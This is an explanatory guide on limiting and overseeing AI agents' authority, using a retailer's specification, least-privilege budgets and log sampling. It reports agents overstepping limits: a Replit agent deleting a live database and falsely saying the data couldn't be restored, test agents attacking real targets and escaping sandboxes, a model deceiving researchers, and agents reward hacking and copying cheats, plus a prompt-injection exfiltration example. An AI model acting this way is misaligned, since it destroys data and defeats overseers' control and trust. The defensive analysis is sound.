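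Setting limits also requires knowing what each tool does. Deleting a customer might automatically delete that customer's orders, so 500 deletions could remove 10,000 rows. Zhou and Zhang propose *effect contracts*, which describe what each tool can read, send and change. Software could compare these contracts with the specification before the agent acts. If a contract omits the orders, the check will miss their deletion. A contract can also become outdated if the tool's behavior changes but its name doesn't.

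### What software can enforce

*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) examined 126 written safety and security requirements for customer-service agents, a car's voice assistant and an assistant for medical records. Ordinary program code could enforce 74% of them, and 95% of those needed only simple checks, such as confirming that a ticket belongs to the customer who wants to cancel it. A language model had written the medical rules, so the proportions might differ for real hospitals' rules.

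These simple checks are often missing. In one benchmark, an airline's agent could cancel a flight that the passenger had already taken, because the rule against it appeared only in the agent's instructions. When agents had only instructions to follow, they broke rules that code could have enforced in 20% to 78% of tasks. Putting the rules into code eliminated a large class of these violations, and the agents completed at least as many tasks as before. Hong and colleagues think the error messages may help, since an agent that learns why an action failed can try a permitted one.

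Four kinds of requirements were hard to enforce: using the right tone, not making things up, following a procedure in order, and using common sense. One rule barred an agent from offering compensation unless the customer explicitly asked, but software can't reliably tell what counts as asking. Hong and colleagues suggest a weaker but more precise rule, which blocks compensation until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". A program can check that, but a customer who writes "I want my money back" would get nothing. The company has to decide whether reliable enforcement justifies refusing such customers.

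Most fields in the retailer's specification have a part that software can check and a part that it can't.

| Field | What software can check | What a person has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Whether the agent may call it | Whether the tool still does what its description claims |
| Purpose | Which schedule or ticket started the job | Whether the stated reason is the real one |
| Permitted targets | Whether the destination is on the list | Whether the store is secure enough |
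| Prohibited uses | Bans on a particular tool or target | Bans that depend on a reason, such as debugging |
| Limits | The number of records or backups | Whether 500 is a sensible number |
| Approver | Whether the right person approved this version of the request | Whether she understood it |
| Record | Whether the log entry is complete | Whether the explanation is true |
| Expiry date | Whether the date has passed | Whether to renew |

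Purpose is the hardest field to enforce because it depends on why someone wants the action. Another language model could compare each request with the stated purpose and flag the ones that don't fit. That would catch a developer who openly mentions debugging, but the model can make mistakes, and a false explanation could mislead it. So the retailer should turn as much of the purpose as it can into targets and limits, and have a person review the unusual requests that remain.

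The person also needs enough information to judge the request. Surapani and colleagues criticize prompts that ask only whether to allow an action. They recommend showing the operation, its inputs, the data involved and the sources that led the agent to propose it. They also recommend letting the person narrow the request, as well as approve or refuse it. For the 2,000 deletions, the database manager would see the rule the agent used to find duplicates and a sample of the matching pairs. If the sample included a father and son with the same name and address, she could approve deletions only for pairs that also share a date of birth.

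## Handling agent actions that nobody listed

The retailer's specification covers two tools in detail, but an agent that works every night will eventually meet a situation nobody anticipated. An *unlisted action* is one that the authority specification neither permits nor forbids. If software blocks every unlisted action, the agent can only report the problem and leave the job undone. General tools such as a web browser or a command line are harder to control, because permission to use one covers thousands of actions that nobody has thought about.

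### Agents that exceeded their authority

In July 2025, the tech entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing Replit's coding agent when it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. According to Fortune (2025), the system was under a freeze on changes, and the agent had explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval. The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but he was able to restore it.

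When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had panicked. This is weak evidence of why it deleted the database, because a model can produce a plausible explanation unrelated to what caused its action. The agent's permissions explain more, since they allowed it to delete the live database and the only safeguard was written instructions. Replit responded by automatically separating live databases from the ones developers experiment on, which should prevent such a deletion whatever the agent's reasons. It also improved its tools for restoring data and began work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything.

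Unlike a single incident, tests can show how often agents do this, at least under the conditions the testers choose. The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models, ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times. In 10 of those runs, agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet against real people and organizations. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes the most serious, in which an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. The institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it and knew of no real-world harm, according to Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*.

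The institute had given the agents internet access, turned off filters against cyber misuse and set them a hacking task, so an agent working as an office assistant would probably attack strangers in fewer than 8% of its jobs. The agents still used a permitted tool, the internet connection, against targets that nobody had approved.

In other tests by the AI Security Institute, models had to find a hidden string of characters in a simulated environment while following clear rules. The Decoder reports that all five models sometimes took shortcuts or prohibited actions, at rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. An evaluator who checked only whether the model had found the string could have counted some of those runs as successes. As Zhou and Zhang point out, completing a task doesn't show that the agent stayed within its authority. The institute has people read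 the transcripts for this reason.

OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during testing in 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Anthropic and Meta have also reported agents getting out of isolated test environments. OpenAI later tested the safeguards its public products had at the time of the incident and concluded that they would have prevented it. If so, the incident is better evidence about the risks of internal testing than about the risks to customers.

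Newer models can be better at staying within their authority. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI canceled the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, before its planned October release (CNA, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that, in tests, the model had tried to deceive researchers and to act beyond the scope of its tasks. OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). So a company that replaces the model behind its agent can't assume that the new one will respect limits as well as the old one did.

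### Stop, ask, take a reversible step, or act

An agent that meets an unlisted action has four options.

| Response | When it fits | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stop and report | Waiting costs little, or the action may break a prohibition | Someone may be relying on the unfinished job |
| Ask and wait | A person can answer in time | The person may not answer, or may approve without reading |
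| Take a reversible step, then report | Delay would cause harm, and staff have tested how to undo the step | The step may have side effects that nobody can undo |
| Take an irreversible action, then report | Nothing else would prevent serious harm to people | The agent may have misjudged the danger |

An agent can combine some of these, for example by asking a question and taking a reversible step while it waits. Unlike an officer in a fight, an agent can usually send a message before it acts, so asking is the better default. If nobody answers, the agent should stop unless the specification provides for an emergency.

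The agent shouldn't decide what is reversible. Replit's agent wrongly reported that the data couldn't be recovered. Another agent could make the opposite mistake and delete something because it wrongly assumes there is a backup. Staff can test in advance which steps can be undone and give the agent a list of them. Pausing a scheduled job would probably be on the list, but sending an email would not.

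Surapani and colleagues want every consequential action to be traceable to a person, within what that person delegated, and open to challenge afterward. An unlisted action is hard to trace to a person because nobody delegated it. The specification should therefore name someone responsible for anything the agent does under an exception.

### Developers' rules for their models

Developers also publish rules for how their models should behave. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) describes a draft that ranks human control above finishing a task, so a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft hadn't yet used the draft in training, so there are no results to judge it by. The company plans a revised version to guide development from 2027.

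Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, takes a similar position. It says it is better for Claude to report that it can't do a task as specified than to try to get around a safeguard. It also says that waiting for a person can waste time, and suggests that Claude look for ways to keep working, such as asking a question or making its choices easy to reverse. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec says models should act within an agreed scope of autonomy and favor steps that are easy to reverse.

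Microsoft's rule is the simplest, and it would have covered the Replit case, in which an agent deleted a database against an explicit instruction. It is less helpful when there is no rule to work around. Anthropic's and OpenAI's texts offer more guidance for those cases, but they leave the model to judge what is reversible and how urgent the problem is. None of these texts can replace software permissions, because training makes a model more likely to follow a rule but doesn't guarantee it.

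### People who approve everything

Asking a person to approve an action works only if the person considers the request. Users of one coding agent approved 93% of its requests, but a high approval rate doesn't show whether people considered them.

A company can check whether its approver catches bad requests by planting some that ought to be refused. The retailer could occasionally ask its database manager to approve the deletion of invented customer records that plainly aren't duplicates. If she approves nine out of ten, the approval step delays the agent but offers little protection. That may not be her fault, since she may be getting forty hard-to-read requests a day.

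The best remedy is to ask less often. The retailer could permit routine requests in advance, combine related ones and save individual questions for actions with serious effects. It should also treat a manager's silence as a refusal.

If an attacker has planted a malicious instruction in something the agent read, the agent's own account of why it needs permission may repeat the attacker's justification. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (October 2026) recommends building the explanation shown to the approver from facts recorded by the system that issues permissions, such as the original task and the access requested.

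### Elastic least privilege

The same paper proposes a way to expand an agent's authority during a task without asking a person each time. Under *elastic least privilege*, an agent starts with a small *baseline* of permissions. It can acquire more within an *envelope* its owner sets, but never the combinations of permissions that the organization forbids (the *ceiling*). Each extra permission expires after a fixed time and uses up part of a budget that refills gradually.

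The price of a permission depends on what it allows and what else the agent already holds. In the paper's example, read access has a weight of 1, write access 3 and administrative access 9. The system multiplies the total weight by 1/(1 − *f*), where *f* is the share of a forbidden combination that the agent has reached. In this case, the combination is untrusted content, sensitive data and a way to send information out or change something. The factor is 1.5 with one of the three elements and 3 with two, and the system always refuses the third.

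Suppose someone asks a coding agent to fix a fault in a public project. The agent has already read public comments, which count as untrusted content, so reading the code uses 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 units a minute. Write access lets the agent change something, which raises the rate to (1 + 3) × 3 = 12 units a minute, and repeated requests add 2 more. The agent reads for six minutes, then holds both permissions for another six at 14 units a minute, using 9 + 84 = 93 units. If it had taken both permissions at the start and held them for twenty minutes, it would have used 20 × 12 = 240.

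In a second example, a malicious comment directs the agent to collect the user's private code and publish it. The agent gains read access to eight private projects before the next one would exceed its budget. The owner then gets one message about 22 more projects instead of 22 separate requests, and is far more likely to notice that something is wrong. The ceiling blocks publication even after the agent loses access to the private code, since the agent may still have a copy of what it read.

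These figures come from a short simulation with values chosen to illustrate the idea. Nobody has yet shown that real models would respond to the prices. Models may ignore them, or save units by doing the job badly. There is clearer evidence that something like this is needed. In one benchmark, 6 of 11 agents chose a more powerful tool than necessary in over 30% of cases.

A budget also can't prevent harm that happens in seconds, because an agent with even brief access to a private file can leak it. The paper therefore recommends forbidding irreversible actions or requiring approval for each one. For unlisted actions, the envelope lets an owner approve a range of access without foreseeing every use of it, but someone still has to decide on actions outside that range.

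### A disk that fills at 3 a.m.

Suppose the retailer's database sits on a disk with 20 gigabytes free. At 3 a.m. the disk begins filling at 1 gigabyte a minute, so in 20 minutes it will be full and the website will stop taking orders. The database manager doesn't answer. The agent has a tool for managing jobs and files on the server, but the specification doesn't mention disk space. Most of the new data comes from an overnight sales report, which is writing 0.8 gigabytes a minute.

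| Possible action | Effect | Can staff undo it? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause the sales report | Slows filling to 0.2 GB a minute | Yes, by restarting it | Take this step first |
| Move old reports to a spare disk | Frees 10 GB | Yes, by moving them back | Take this step if more time is needed |
| Delete server logs | Frees 15 GB | No | Refuse, because staff may need them to find the cause |
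| Delete old backups | Frees 200 GB | No | Refuse, because the specification prohibits it |

Deleting the backups would solve the problem for the night, and an agent whose only goal was to keep the website running might do it. But the retailer would then be unable to recover if something else went wrong.

The agent should message the manager and a named deputy at once, and wait five minutes for a reply. By then 15 gigabytes of free space are left. Pausing the report makes that space last 75 minutes, until 4:20 a.m. Moving the old reports adds another 50 minutes, until 5:10. The agent keeps calling throughout. If nobody has answered by then, the website stops taking orders. The retailer loses some sales but keeps its data. If the retailer can't accept that loss, it should pay someone to be on call rather than let the agent delete data.

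Waiting too long also has a downside. If the agent had waited fifteen minutes before pausing the report, only 5 gigabytes would have been left, enough for 25 minutes.

The retailer could write an emergency exception with these conditions:

- The company's monitoring system predicts that a service will fail within an hour. A message that the agent has read isn't enough, because an attacker could have written it.
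- The agent has contacted the approver and the deputy, and has waited a quarter of the time remaining.
- The agent takes only steps from a short list that staff have tested undoing, beginning with the one that changes least.
- All prohibitions still apply.
- The exception ends when a person replies, or after two hours. The agent then takes no further steps, and leaves the existing ones in place for a person to reverse.
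- The agent reports each step immediately, and someone reviews the incident the next day, including whether the agent itself caused the problem.

Once the retailer has written this list, pausing the report is a listed action. In an emergency that nobody foresaw, the agent can still only call for help. That is strict, but the alternative is to give the agent broad emergency powers, which an attacker or a confused agent could use even when there is no emergency. Elastic least privilege would suit the listed steps well, because the agent could acquire permission to pause jobs when needed and lose it soon afterward.

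### Problems that fall between agents

When several agents share a job, none of them may be responsible for a problem that nobody listed. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Aligning AI Teams*, using a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They asked the agents to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. The agents couldn't do both, so they had to choose between safety and cost. With 28 sepsis cases among 100 test patients, catching 95% meant treating at least 27 people at $4,000 each, which alone comes to $1,080 per patient.

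In some runs, one agent wrote the whole program. In others, a project-manager agent divided the work among eight coding agents, all using the same model. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less for two less capable models. But on another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five, at 3 points. A company therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of one agent, or from the same team's results on a different task.

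Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. They had another model read the transcripts, and it found that teams were less likely to test the finished program, to notice that it was missing patients, and to try to fix it. These three behaviors statistically accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task, but much less on the news task, where the pattern was consistent for only one model.

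The coding agents had mostly kept to their assignments, as a careful authority specification would require. But an assignment narrow enough to keep an agent within its authority can also prevent it from fixing a dangerous fault in someone else's part of the program.

Having agents review one another's code did not reliably help, and neither did a group chat or a rule that coders must report safety concerns to the project manager. The reporting rule may have failed because agents that never run the finished program have few concerns to report. Naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, worked better, on average raising the share of sepsis cases caught by 26 percentage points over an ordinary team. A safety document written by the project manager raised it by 15 points, and the two together raised it by 32. On the news task, the combination brought teams to within a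 few points of a single agent for every model except Opus 4.6, whose teams remained 8 points behind.

All the models were Anthropic's, and the researchers set goals that couldn't all be met together, so the gaps may differ in other work. The safety lead also needed access to every file, which conflicts with least privilege. A company could instead let the lead test the whole system and block its release, but leave the repairs to the other agents. Srinivasan and colleagues didn't test that arrangement.

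### Cheating that spreads

Agents in a team can also learn bad habits from one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments on *reward hacking*, passing an automated check by exploiting a flaw in it. He gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code would fail it. He told them not to write code to fit the test and to report any task they couldn't complete as specified.

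Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then gave agents a shared record of their teammates' submissions, each labeled accepted or rejected. Once the record showed an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

In new teams, a third of agents cheated before the record contained anything, so they had no example to copy. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions saying that the system accepted code that passed the visible tests. With that sentence, 30 of 68 agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 without it. The agents still had the explicit rule against cheating, but many followed the description of what the system would accept instead.

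Rejecting a cheat did not always stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them also cheated. The rejection may have influenced those agents less than the working code, which showed them how to pass the test. Warnings worked better when they came early. After an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents copied an unlabeled cheat, but 82% copied one that the system had already accepted.

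Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each able to see six neighbors' work. Of the agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The cheating didn't always last, since every agent in those networks followed the rule on the next problem.

Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, and in most of them Vaid planted the first cheat himself. Results also varied greatly by model. In all 84 cases where Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than an OpenAI model, so a model's good record in one setting may not carry over to another.

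Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests, and getting warnings to the team before the system accepts anything. The retailer should take similar care with exceptions. If the database manager approves an unusual deletion once, other agents that read the approval in a shared log may treat it as general permission. Each approval should state that it covers only one action. Agents that don't need to see it shouldn't have access to it, because they can't copy an exception they never see. Vaid didn't test either of these measures.

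### Measuring drift in an agent's logs

An agent can drift from its purpose as gradually as police drones did, but its calls are easier to record and count. An *off-purpose call* is a tool call that serves none of the purposes in the specification. The retailer's agent searches customer records to find duplicates, and employees gradually discover that it will also look up customers for other reasons. The figures below are invented.

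| | First month | Four months later |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 1,000 | 1,400 |
| Off-purpose calls | 12 | 98 |
| Off-purpose share | 1.2% | 7.0% |
| Chance that a random sample of 100 contains at least one | About 70% | Over 99% |
| Chance that it contains four or more | About 3% | About 93% |

Off-purpose calls rose about eightfold, but the agent was also busier. The share, which allows for this, rose nearly sixfold.

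The retailer can't know the true totals without checking every call, so in practice it has to rely on a sample. In the first month, 98.8% of calls are on-purpose, so the chance that 100 random calls are all on-purpose is 0.988^100, or about 30%. That leaves about a 70% chance of finding at least one that isn't. Four months later, when 93% of calls are on-purpose, the chance that all 100 are on-purpose is 0.93^100, or less than one in a thousand.

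A reviewer therefore learns little from a single off-purpose call, because she would probably find one in either month. A better trigger for a full review is four or more off-purpose calls in the sample. That would happen in about 3% of samples at the original rate and about 93% at the later rate. The retailer could use a lower trigger if it minds missing drift more than unnecessary reviews.

A sample is a poor way to find a rare disaster. If only one of the 1,400 calls had exposed the whole database, a sample of 100 would miss it 93% of the time. The retailer should check every large deletion and every transfer of data outside the company, and sample the rest.

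When the trigger is reached, the reviewer should sort the off-purpose calls by reason. If, say, 71 of the 98 are lookups for the sales team, the retailer can approve that purpose, with its own limits, or block it. To make sure somebody decides, the specification could set the permission to search to expire 14 days after the trigger unless the database manager and the head of data protection renew it. If the trigger is never reached, the permission would expire on June 30, 2027, along with the agent's other permissions.

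If the retailer approves the sales lookups, the off-purpose count falls from 98 to 27 without any change in what the agent does. The reviewer should therefore keep reporting the count under the original purposes alongside the new count, so that whoever renews the permission in June can see how much of the drop came from rewriting the list.
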